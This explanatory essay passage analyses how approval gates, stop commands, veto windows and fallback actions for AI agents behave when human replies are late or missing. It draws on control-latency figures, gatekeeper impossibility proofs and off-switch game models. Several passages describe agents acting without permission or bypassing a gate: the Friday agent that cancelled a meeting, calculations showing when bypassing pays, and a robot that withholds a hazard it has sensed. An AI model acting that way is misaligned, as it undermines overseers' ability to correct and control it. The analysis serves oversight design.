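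Messages can also get lost. Zhu and colleagues describe the common practice of setting an upper limit on each message's delay and treating anything later as lost. But a supervisor cannot detect that a message about a change is missing if it was not expecting one. The company could have the account register report every minute that nothing has changed, and disable payments whenever the latest report is more than two minutes old. A lost report might then delay a payment, but it could not cause the company to pay a new account that nobody had checked.

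Zhu and colleagues report that when messages between two controllers can take arbitrarily long, no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether controllers exist that satisfy a given set of response requirements. The same is true when the controllers cannot communicate at all.

### Asking first or stopping later

An approval gate makes the action wait for a reply, so procedural safety holds even if the reply is late or lost, as long as the gate covers every route to the action. A stop command lets the agent continue until the message arrives, so the agent keeps going if that message is delayed or lost.

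Let D be the time from the first sign of trouble until the stop takes effect, and H the time from that sign until the harm. The stop can prevent the harm only if

D < H, where D = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect

This assumes that the pause or cancel function has no defects. If the agent repeats a harmful action r times per second, up to rD of them happen before the stop takes effect.

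Suppose the agent pays each of the 1,000 proposals immediately and the bank makes each payment final after five minutes. All 980 genuine suppliers get their money on time. A reviewer who objects within five minutes saves 40,000 euros per forged invoice, but if all 20 objections come later, the company loses 800,000 euros. With an approval gate and a reviewer who recognises every fraud, the company loses nothing to forgers, but it owes 78,400 euros in late fees on the 98 genuine invoices still unanswered at midnight. Paying first and allowing objections afterwards works better where objections reliably arrive in time or mistakes cost little.

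OpenAI has published a figure for the last part of D. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for the company's research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.

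2. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.

3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in this permission check, and OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until the service returns. Because a failure of the control system also stops the model, this design is more like a gate with automatically renewed permissions than an ordinary stop command.

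Even a short delay can allow many actions. An agent that makes two tool calls per second could make 70 calls during a 35-second delay. *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delays* (2023) measures delays in clock ticks, whereas some earlier work counts the events that can occur before a message arrives. For a fast agent, the number of events is the better guide to possible damage. Blocking further model output does not, by itself, stop a script the agent has already started.

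The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If nobody could dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the company had to pause the activity. Under these targets and the later 35-second limit, a job could run for an hour and 35 seconds after detection, long enough to make 7,270 calls at the same rate. According to 凤凰网, the monitoring models can now also pause a job themselves, without waiting for a person.

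A stop command is safer when it is not the only barrier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes, or closed computing environments, for models under research. An agent in a sandbox with no connection to a bank cannot make a payment, however late the stop command arrives.

### Replacing the reviewer with fixed rules

Software can check a proposal in milliseconds, so replacing the reviewer with a fixed checker would nearly eliminate the response delay. This works well when the rule concerns facts available to the software. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. In Sterling's design, the agents send proposals to a central program, which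 checks them against the whole budget and rejects any that would break the limit.

Sterling proves that the declared limits hold whatever the agents propose, although a badly written rule would still lead to bad decisions. The software can check a budget limit against its own records, but those records may not show whether an invoice is genuine.

Another problem arises when the proposal is a program that the checker must approve before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The gatekeeper can read the program's code and has no time limit.

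Pérez-Acle proves that no two such rulebooks can correctly classify every program under any one of three rules: never perform a forbidden operation, never let the output depend on a secret, and eventually answer every request. For forbidden operations, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any computation C. Write a program that runs C and performs the forbidden operation if C ever finishes.

2. This program is safe exactly when C runs forever.

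3. Suppose a rulebook had evidence for every safe program and for no unsafe one. One could then run C and search for this evidence at the same time. Either C would finish, or the search would show that it never does. This would settle for every computation whether it finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The rulebook for forbidden programs can be complete in this case, because running an unsafe program long enough will reveal the violation. Neither rulebook can be complete for requirements about keeping secrets or answering every request.

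The program need not look suspicious. One of Pérez-Acle's examples tests the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Certifying this program as safe would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem. For any correct rulebook of n bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program never performs the operation and is safe.

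If the program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can always find the answer by running the program in a sandbox until the limit. Under standard assumptions about how efficiently one program can simulate another, any advance check that is right about every program must take roughly the whole time limit on some of them. A much faster check must get some programs wrong or leave some undecided.

These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that finite rules are impossible, that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. Each of the three rules can be stated briefly and exactly, but no procedure can check it for every program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was atypical and came mainly from programs built to defeat the checker. The gatekeeper also does not need to classify every program if there is a checkable list that includes all the programs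 it must admit and none that it must refuse. For instance, a company might require its gatekeeper to admit only programs written in a restricted language without payment commands, and send all others to a reviewer.

An approval gate can often avoid the problem by checking each action just before it happens. It doesn't have to predict whether a script will ever try to make a payment, because it can hold the payment when the script attempts it. The theorem matters when the gate must approve or reject a whole script and nothing checks the script's individual actions. A human reviewer who had to provide checkable evidence for every safe script would face the same limit.

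Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper cannot always determine what a program will do, even when it has the whole program. This limit differs from the one on the two silent evenings, when the gate lacks information.

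## What happens at the deadline: refuse, proceed or fall back

At midnight, 98 genuine and 2 fraudulent payments still have no reply. The gate can keep waiting, refuse the payments, make them, or take a fallback action the company chose beforehand. Another design is to announce each payment from the start and make it unless someone objects. These designs depend on different assumptions about how fast people reply, and they fail in different ways when those assumptions are wrong.

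### Five ways to treat silence

A gate that waits without limit holds the payment until a reply arrives. If the reviewer approves a genuine invoice at 09:00 the next morning, the company pays the supplier then and owes the late fee.

A gate that fails closed also holds the payment, but at midnight it discards every unanswered proposal and ignores later replies, so an approval at 09:00 has no effect. The advantage is that the decision not to pay is final at midnight, so the agent can ask the supplier for more time. Old requests also do not pile up.

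The agent can also resubmit the payment for approval, which helps if each attempt allows more time than the last. Suppose the reviewer always answers within five hours, but the designer doesn't know this. With time limits of one, two, four and eight hours, the first three requests may expire, but the fourth will be answered in time. If the limit were one hour every time, all the requests could expire. Increasing the limits doesn't guarantee an answer in time if the reviewer's delays can grow too, because each reply might come just after its request has expired.

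If no one has replied by midnight, a gate that fails open lets the payments go through. All 98 genuine suppliers are paid on time, but the two forgers get 80,000 euros.

In a veto window, the gate gives notice at 18:00 that it will pay an invoice at midnight, and then pays unless someone has objected. If nobody replies, the result is the same as failing open. But reviewers don't need to reply to genuine invoices, so a reviewer who checks all 1,000 proposals only has to object to the 20 forged ones. An objection stops a payment only if it arrives by midnight.

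A fallback action gives the gate a third option at midnight, besides paying or refusing. For example, the company might pay the 40,000 euros into an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until the reviewer decides. If the supplier's contract counts this as payment on time, the company owes no late fee, and if the invoice is forged, the company gets its money back. The gate still has to do the same thing on both silent evenings, but escrow is acceptable on both.

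The table covers cases where the reviewer decides correctly, the software works and the fallback action is safe whenever it runs. In the second column, the gate allows at least Δ for a reply. For the veto window, only objections have to arrive within Δ.

| Design | Every reply arrives within a known time Δ | Every request eventually gets a reply | No guarantee of any reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | No unsafe action executes. Every safe proposal executes once its reply arrives, within Δ. | No unsafe action executes. Every safe proposal executes eventually. | No unsafe action executes. Safe proposals may wait forever. |
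| Fail closed | Same as waiting | No unsafe action executes. The gate may discard safe proposals. | Same as with eventual replies |
| Fail open | Same as waiting | Unsafe actions may execute. Every safe proposal executes by the deadline. | Same as with eventual replies |
| Veto window | No unsafe action executes. Every safe proposal executes when the window ends. | Unsafe actions may execute. Every safe proposal executes when the window ends. | Same as with eventual replies |
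| Fallback action | Same as waiting, and the fallback never runs | No unsafe action executes. The fallback may replace safe proposals. | Same as with eventual replies |

All five designs work if replies arrive within the known bound, so the choice between them matters when a reply is late. If a reply takes seven hours instead of six, an agent that needs explicit approval pays a genuine supplier late or not at all, which is a failure of liveness but not of safety. With a veto window, the agent pays a forger because the veto arrives too late, so safety itself depends on the timing assumption.

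### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted to get its nuclear bombers into the air at the first warning of a Soviet attack, when nobody could yet be sure that the warning was real. In the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* of 1958, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, the head of the Air Force described a procedure called "Fail Safe", later known as positive control:

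1. Before take-off, each crew learns a point on its route where it must turn back unless it has received a "go" word.

2. On a warning, the bombers take off and fly towards their targets while commanders find out whether the attack is real.

3. At the turning point, a crew that has received the word continues. Every other crew flies home.

A crew that received the order still had to check it with its base, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. The National Security Archive records that President Eisenhower approved the system in 1958.

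In the Air Force's tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. In a real war, about one bomber in twenty would therefore have turned back although its commanders wanted it to continue. If the rule had instead been to continue unless recalled, and recall orders got lost equally often, one bomber in twenty would have flown on towards its target after a false alarm.

The procedure needs a reversible first stage. The memorandum rules out launching missiles on an uncertain warning because they could not be recalled.

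It also depended on the crews following the instruction to turn back, which no mechanism enforced. The historian William Burr (2010) cites the memoir of a former Air Force pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that B-52 bombers had no electronic lock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its weapons.

The memorandum also claimed that launching the bombers did not carry "the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. The Air Force later kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously under positive control. No crew attacked without an order, but keeping the bombers in the air to wait for one was dangerous. Burr notes that the programme ended after crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive debris.

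### A week to object

Optimistic rollups are the best-known use of a veto window in software. A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public blockchain, and reports only the results to it, which is cheaper. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, put the value held in the three leading rollups at over $30 billion in February 2025. Ethereum does not check each result. It relies on objections:

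1. Someone posts a claim about the rollup's new balances, together with a deposit.

2. A challenge period of about a week begins, in which others can dispute the claim.

3. In a dispute, the two sides take turns submitting moves to Ethereum. An honest participant whose moves all arrive in time wins, and the loser forfeits the deposit.

4. If no challenge succeeds, Ethereum confirms the claim, and people can withdraw money on the basis of it.

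A thief who claims other people's money therefore only has to keep objections out until the period ends. *Stage 1 update*, by the rollup-rating website L2BEAT, compares this with an ordinary Ethereum account. A malicious majority of validators, the participants who decide what enters the blockchain, could block an account holder's transactions but could not move the money, because a transfer needs the holder's signature. In a rollup, the same majority could block an objection and let a thief take the money.

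L2BEAT derives the usual seven days from this threat. It allows about six days for everyone else to detect the attack and switch to a version of Ethereum without the malicious majority, and one day to settle the dispute. For rollups at an intermediate stage of development, it has since dropped the requirement to withstand such a majority and lowered the minimum to five days. One day covers attackers who bribe validators, and the other four cover network failures. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had discussed an upper bound of 12 hours based on the network's worst past incidents, and four days is eight times that. These periods are judgements about how long a delay could last, and a longer one would break the safety guarantee.

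Berger and colleagues calculate how much protection a given period offers against bribery. The defender needs to get N moves into the blockchain within T blocks, with at most one move per block. In each block, the defender offers a fee to include the next move, and the attacker can keep it out by paying at least as much. If the defender has a budget D and the attacker a budget A, the attacker can always win exactly when:

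A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

In the proof, if the defender offers D/N every time, the attacker can let at most N − 1 moves through, so it must block at least T − N + 1 and pay at least D/N for each. An attacker with less than (T − N + 1)D/N therefore loses. An attacker with enough money can win by blocking every offer of D/N or less and letting higher ones through, because the defender cannot afford N offers above D/N.

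Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. If the defender has $14 million and needs one move, blocking it for a day costs the attacker about $100 billion, which matches the figures L2BEAT uses. If the dispute takes ten moves, the attacker needs only $10 billion. A longer window makes the attack more expensive because the attacker has to win nearly every block, while the defender needs only a few.

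This replaces an assumption about time with one about money, but someone must still notice the false claim and send the objection. Other designs state their timing assumptions directly. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a design for moving assets to and from Bitcoin, assumes that no attacker can delay messages for the whole window. *Dave* (2024), a method for settling rollup disputes, assumes that every transaction arrives eventually, but that an adversary can delay transactions by a limited amount of time. Its penalties for missed deadlines have to allow for that delay.

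A wrong assumption about how time is measured can also change a deadline. L2BEAT reports that the challenge period of Arbitrum One, a large rollup, was 6 days and 8 hours because its settings assumed 13 seconds per block. Ethereum's move to 12-second blocks unintentionally shortened the time for objections. In an approval gate that fails closed, the same mistake would only have made some requests expire early.

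A second waiting period can catch some failures of the first. Base's *Bridge integration* describes a delay after a dispute ends, when a "Guardian" can cancel the result before anyone withdraws money. This helps if the dispute software is faulty, but the Guardian must act before that period ends.

### Is refusing always safe?

Security engineers usually recommend refusing by default. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information in computers, meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is locked out and complains, as an unpaid supplier would in the payment example. If the system allows access by default, a forgotten prohibition lets in the wrong person, such as the forger who receives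 40,000 euros, and that person has no reason to report it.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents. Every mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and a single fail or unknown blocks the action, however good the other results are. If a required review misses its deadline, the agent must defer the action or stop, "never auto-approval".

Zabolotnii compared this strict rule with one that adds up risk scores and allows the action if the total is low enough. In constructed cases from agentic coding, the scoring rule, with its example settings, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With settings chosen afterwards, it matched the strict rule on every case. A model from another company then wrote 124 more cases without access to the checks, and both rules let through 35 of the 79 actions they should have blocked. Those actions involved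 problems that no check looked for, so they couldn't be stopped by failing closed, which only helps when an existing check gives no answer.

Refusing when no reply arrives works for file access and most payments, because the situation stays acceptable while nothing happens. But if a car's software stops steering at 100 km/h because the driver has not replied, the car leaves the road. Even bringing the car to a stop can cause trouble. Waymo's driverless cars blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to answer.

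A car whose software does nothing still satisfies outcome safety as defined earlier, because no unsafe action executes. The designer of such a system also has to count the harm from doing nothing. The wording of the request can hide this harm. Suppose an agent in a hospital notices that a patient's blood pressure is falling and asks a nurse for permission to stop a drug infusion. If the gate fails closed, treating silence as refusal, the drug keeps flowing. If the agent instead had to ask for permission to continue the infusion, the same rule would stop the drug.

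### A fallback approved in advance

The usual answer is to choose a safe action beforehand and have people approve it while there is time to think. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for cars that keep themselves in a lane on motorways. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first entered into force in January 2021. When the system reaches a situation that it can't handle, it asks the driver to take over:

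1. The system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car just because it is waiting for the driver.

2. Within four seconds, it makes the warning more urgent.

3. If the driver does not take over, the system starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand.

4. The car comes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach. The system aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Afterwards, the car may not move off until someone operates it manually.

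If the system knows it will have to stop driving, for instance at a motorway exit, it must prompt the driver to take over early enough to complete the manoeuvre before that point. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². Unless the car slows down earlier, the system must therefore prompt the driver at least 524 metres before the exit.

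The same calculation applies to any gate with a fallback action:

latest time to ask = deadline − time allowed for a reply − time the fallback takes

If the escrow payment takes 30 minutes and has to arrive by midnight, the gate must start it by 23:30. A reviewer who receives the request at 18:00 then has five and a half hours to reply.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs a reply. The driver must sit in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand at most 15 seconds later. Zabolotnii proposes a similar check for AI agents. Before relying on a review, the agent confirms that a qualified person can complete it by the deadline.

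Some situations leave no time to ask. When a collision is imminent, the system brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

A fallback is useful only in situations where it is safe. The regulation limits the situations the system can face by allowing it only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, so the car can try to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in traffic. In June 2026 the UN adopted wider rules for systems that handle all driving tasks. These systems must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026).

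Advance approval can satisfy procedural safety if it specifies the fallback and the conditions for using it. "If nobody replies by 23:30, pay this sum into this escrow account" is specific enough to check, whereas "If nobody replies, do whatever seems best" would leave the decision to the agent.

Sometimes no suitable fallback exists. Suppose an agent detects signs of an intruder on a hospital server and proposes to shut it down. Leaving the server on exposes patient records if the alarm is real, and shutting it down interrupts care if the alarm is false. Cutting the server's internet connection could prevent both harms if the wards can work without it. If they cannot, whatever the agent does without a reply risks one of the harms, and the company running the system has to decide which risk to accept. The argument from the two silent evenings then applies to the fallback too, because it would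 be wrong on one of them.

### What agent software does when nobody replies

Much of the available software leaves this choice to the developer. A blog post by El Bruno (2026), *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, demonstrates one policy for Microsoft's Agent Framework. The sample program requests approval for a simulated share purchase up to five times, waiting five seconds each time. If it has no valid answer after 25 seconds, it denies the request, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." The denial stands for the rest of the user's prompt, so the model cannot keep requesting approval. The time limits, which are short for the demonstration, are set in the sample's own code, because the ordinary console command for reading a user's answer waits forever.

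Amazon's tools handle late approvals differently. In Step Functions, which runs a task as a series of steps, a developer can set a time limit on the step that waits for approval. When the limit passes, the workflow can notify another reviewer or use a safe fallback, which AWS says typically means blocking the operation. Bedrock Agents, which pauses an agent and asks the user to confirm a function call, leaves time limits to the application that called it. A third tool, AgentCore Runtime, can hold a request for hours in the background. But if the developer's waiting code blocks the system's regular health checks, the session ends after 15 minutes, and a reviewer who replies after an hour would find the agent no longer running.

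Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes workflows that can wait for months or years without keeping an agent active. It recommends giving these workflows a time limit, after which the program should escalate or reject the request. Code Mode, another Cloudflare tool, keeps approval requests open until an expiry time the developer sets.

Cloudflare's code examples show how easily a developer could get this wrong. One example checks for an approval and stops with an error if there is none. The basic expense example, with the seven-day limit, goes straight from the wait to processing the expense. If the waiting function returns an empty result when time runs out, as the check in the other example implies, the basic version would process an expense that nobody had approved. If the function raises an error instead, the workflow stops. A developer can find out which happens by setting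 the limit to a few seconds and not replying.

### Halting in a safe state under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. For a car on a motorway, a controlled stop on the hard shoulder could meet this requirement, but switching off the software would not.

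The stop button is for a person who wants to intervene, so this provision does not cover what a system should do when nobody replies. Article 14 does include an approval gate for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by recognising faces in a crowd. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If one of them never answers, the organisation may not act, so this gate fails closed. The law allows exceptions to the two-person rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

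These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, which include Article 14. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

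## How long to wait and what waiting is worth

No rule is right on both silent evenings, but a company can still ask which rule loses less money on average. It needs four numbers:

- F(T), the probability that a reply arrives by the deadline T
- p, the probability that a proposal is unsafe
- L, the loss from executing an unsafe proposal
- B, the loss from blocking a safe one

In the payment example, F is 0.9 at midnight, p is 0.02, L is 40,000 euros, and B, the late fee, is 800 euros.

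### The average cost of silence

Suppose the reviewer is always right and answers safe and unsafe proposals equally quickly. The gate then loses money only when no reply comes, which has probability 1 − F. If it fails closed, silence costs B whenever the proposal was safe. If it fails open, silence costs L whenever the proposal was unsafe. The expected losses per proposal are:

fail closed: (1 − F)(1 − p)B = 0.1 × 0.98 × 800 = 78.40 euros

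fail open: (1 − F)pL = 0.1 × 0.02 × 40,000 = 80 euros

Failing closed is cheaper by 1.60 euros. Since both losses contain the factor 1 − F, it cancels from the comparison. Failing open is cheaper when pL < (1 − p)B, which means:

p < B / (B + L) = 800 / 40,800 = 1.96%

Faster reviewers reduce the cost of silence under either rule, but they don't change which rule is cheaper. A small change in the share of fraud does:

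| Share of fraudulent proposals | Loss if the gate fails closed | Loss if the gate fails open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.20 euros | 40 euros |
| 1.9% | 78.48 euros | 76 euros |
| 2% | 78.40 euros | 80 euros |
| 3% | 77.60 euros | 120 euros |

A company rarely knows this share precisely enough. If it finds 20 frauds among 1,000 past proposals, the usual 95% margin of error runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and the break-even point is in the middle of that range. A wrong choice costs almost nothing if the true share is near that point, but more than 35 euros per proposal if it is at either end. The averages also don't show that failing closed spreads losses over many late fees, while failing open concentrates them in a few large frauds, which a small company might not survive.

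The calculation changes if unsafe requests are more likely than safe ones to go unanswered. Suppose reviewers set suspicious invoices aside to investigate them, so that 20% of the forged invoices are still unanswered at midnight, compared with 10% of the genuine ones. That leaves 98 genuine and 4 forged invoices unanswered. Failing open then costs 160 euros per proposal, while failing closed still costs 78.40. If reviewers instead deal with suspicious invoices first and leave only 5% of the forged ones unanswered, failing open costs 40 euros per proposal.

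The share of fraud among unanswered requests is therefore the number to compare with 1.96%. It is 3.9% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Forgers who learn that a gate fails open can raise this share by sending their invoices on the evening before a public holiday.

A fallback action such as escrow can be cheaper than either refusing or paying by default. With the original figures, each unanswered proposal costs 784 euros on average if the gate refuses it and 800 if the gate pays, so escrow is better if it costs less than 784 euros per proposal.

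### Choosing the deadline

A later deadline leaves fewer requests unanswered, but waiting has a cost too. Suppose each hour of waiting costs w, and let S be the average loss when the gate gives up without a reply. If τ is the response delay, the expected cost of a deadline T is:

C(T) = w × E[min(τ, T)] + (1 − F(T)) × S

The first term counts hours up to the reply or the deadline, whichever comes first. Extending the deadline a little costs w per hour on the requests still open and saves S on those that now get a reply. If h(T) is the hourly rate at which open requests get replies, an extension lowers the cost as long as:

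h(T) × S > w

Suppose each hour of waiting costs 10 euros and giving up costs 784 euros at any time. In the evening, when about 30% of open requests get a reply within the hour, waiting another hour saves about 235 euros on average. Once the reviewer is asleep, the share falls to 1% and the saving to about 8 euros, which is less than the hour costs. A gate that looks only one hour ahead would then give up, even if 60% of the open requests will get a reply at 08:00, nine hours later. Waiting until then would cost 90 euros and save about 470 on average.

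If a contract sets the deadline, the company may be able to pay the supplier to extend it. Suppose 97% of replies arrive by noon the next day. Then 70% of the requests still open at midnight get an answer by noon, so an extension until noon is worth 0.7 × 784 = 548.80 euros for each of those requests. The company should ask for one if it costs less than that.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a research group at the University of Southern California that used software agents with badly chosen deadlines. Each member had an agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings and volunteered its user for presentations. In the first version, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself.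 One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

Users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, 63% of office replies would arrive within a five-minute limit, but only 8% of handheld replies would.

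Their model includes everything in the formula above, plus the quality of the decision the agent would make alone. The agent should take the decision back if the expected cost of further waiting ever exceeds what the user's better judgement is worth. If the hourly cost and the chance of a reply both stay constant, that point never comes, because the expected cost of further waiting is the same after an hour without a reply as it was before.

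Friday could also give the user more time to reply by postponing the meeting. This helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, since extra time makes little difference if the user almost never answers or answers quickly. One Friday agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Its rule left out the nuisance to everyone else, so each delay counted as only a small harm.

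### The off-switch game

So far the company has chosen the rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard model of whether an agent that could act without permission would gain by asking for it. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know how much a certain action is worth to her. She knows this value, called U. Doing nothing is worth 0.

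1. The robot acts at once, switches itself off, or proposes the action and waits.

2. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

A perfect reviewer allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without asking, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and doing nothing looks better, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its gain from deferring is the difference:

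Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with equal probability, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice agrees 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. If Rob instead thinks the range is −10 to 90, asking is worth 40.5 and booking at once is worth 40, so the gain from asking is only 0.5.

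For the payment, U is 800 euros if the invoice is genuine and −40,000 if it is forged. Paying at once yields 784 − 800 = −16 euros on average, so without a reviewer the agent's best choice is to refuse, which yields 0. If it defers to a perfect reviewer, it pays only the genuine invoices and gets 784 euros on average, a gain of 784 euros over refusing.

Now add a waiting cost c. Waiting pays when c < Δ, and for two possible outcomes this becomes:

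c < min((1 − p)B, pL)

The right-hand side is the agent's expected loss without a reviewer, if it either always refuses or always pays, whichever has the smaller expected loss. In the example, the limit is 784 euros. In Rob's second case, a waiting cost of 1 is enough to change the answer, and he would book without asking.

The original result assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the guarantee fails without this assumption, because the best agent will sometimes act on an uncertain guess without giving anyone the chance to stop it. The post sees some benefit in this, since a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but useless.

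To estimate c, one can use the costs listed by Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. They charge w for each period of delay, κ for interrupting the person and η for the time the person spends answering. If the person is available with probability a in each period, a single question waits 1/a periods on average. For an agent with nothing else to do, this gives:

c = w/a + κ + η

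If the reviewer is available in one hour out of four, at random, and a delay costs 10 euros an hour, an interruption 2 euros and an answer 5 euros, then asking costs 47 euros, far below 784 euros.

If the agent lacks a fact, such as an order number, it can also search the company's records before it asks. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the number, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point it is better to ask than to search again.

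Silence reduces the gain further. If only 90% of replies arrive in time and the gate fails closed, waiting is worth 0.9 × 784 = 705.60 euros before costs. When fraud is rare, silence can even make waiting worse than paying at once. Paying at once loses pL to forgers, while waiting loses (1 − F)(1 − p)B in late fees plus the cost of asking. Waiting is therefore better than paying only if:

pL > (1 − F)(1 − p)B + c

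With a fraud share of 0.1%, the left side is 40 euros and the late fees alone are 79.92 euros. The agent would gain about 40 euros per invoice by bypassing the gate, even though the reviewer never makes a mistake and asking costs nothing.

### Reviewers who err or know less than the agent

Reviewers' mistakes also lower the value of waiting. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate it for any pair of error rates. If the reviewer approves a share r of safe proposals and a share e of unsafe ones, waiting is worth:

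(1 − p)rB − peL

Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of genuine invoices and 10% of forged ones. If 2% of invoices are forged, as before, waiting is worth 744.80 − 80 = 664.80 euros, still much better than refusing everything. If only 0.1% are forged, waiting is worth 755.24 euros and paying at once is worth 759.20, so the agent should pay without asking, even if the reply is instant and free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because the right action is already clear and the child's reply would mostly add noise.

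The reply may also get garbled on the way. Neth considers a channel that occasionally swaps "yes" and "no". If this happens 2% of the time and Rob is fairly confident about the hotel, asking is worth 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

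A careful reviewer may still lack something that the agent knows. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an agent has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the agent knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

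| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, without saying which code it has, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs code for version 1.0 immediately, since a mismatch there does little harm, and asks only about code for version 2.0. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best plan here has the agent sometimes act without permission.

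Putting the code's version in the request solves the problem in this case. The user can then approve only the two matching combinations, which is worth 2, and the agent can always ask. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies can make the agent defer less often. In some games, giving the human more information or letting the agent send a short message has this effect under the best joint plan.

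*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket will give way, but the operator can't see this. From experience, the operator expects a hazard 30% of the time, with an average value of −840 if there is one and 430 if there isn't. The overall average is 49, so the operator would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change the decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

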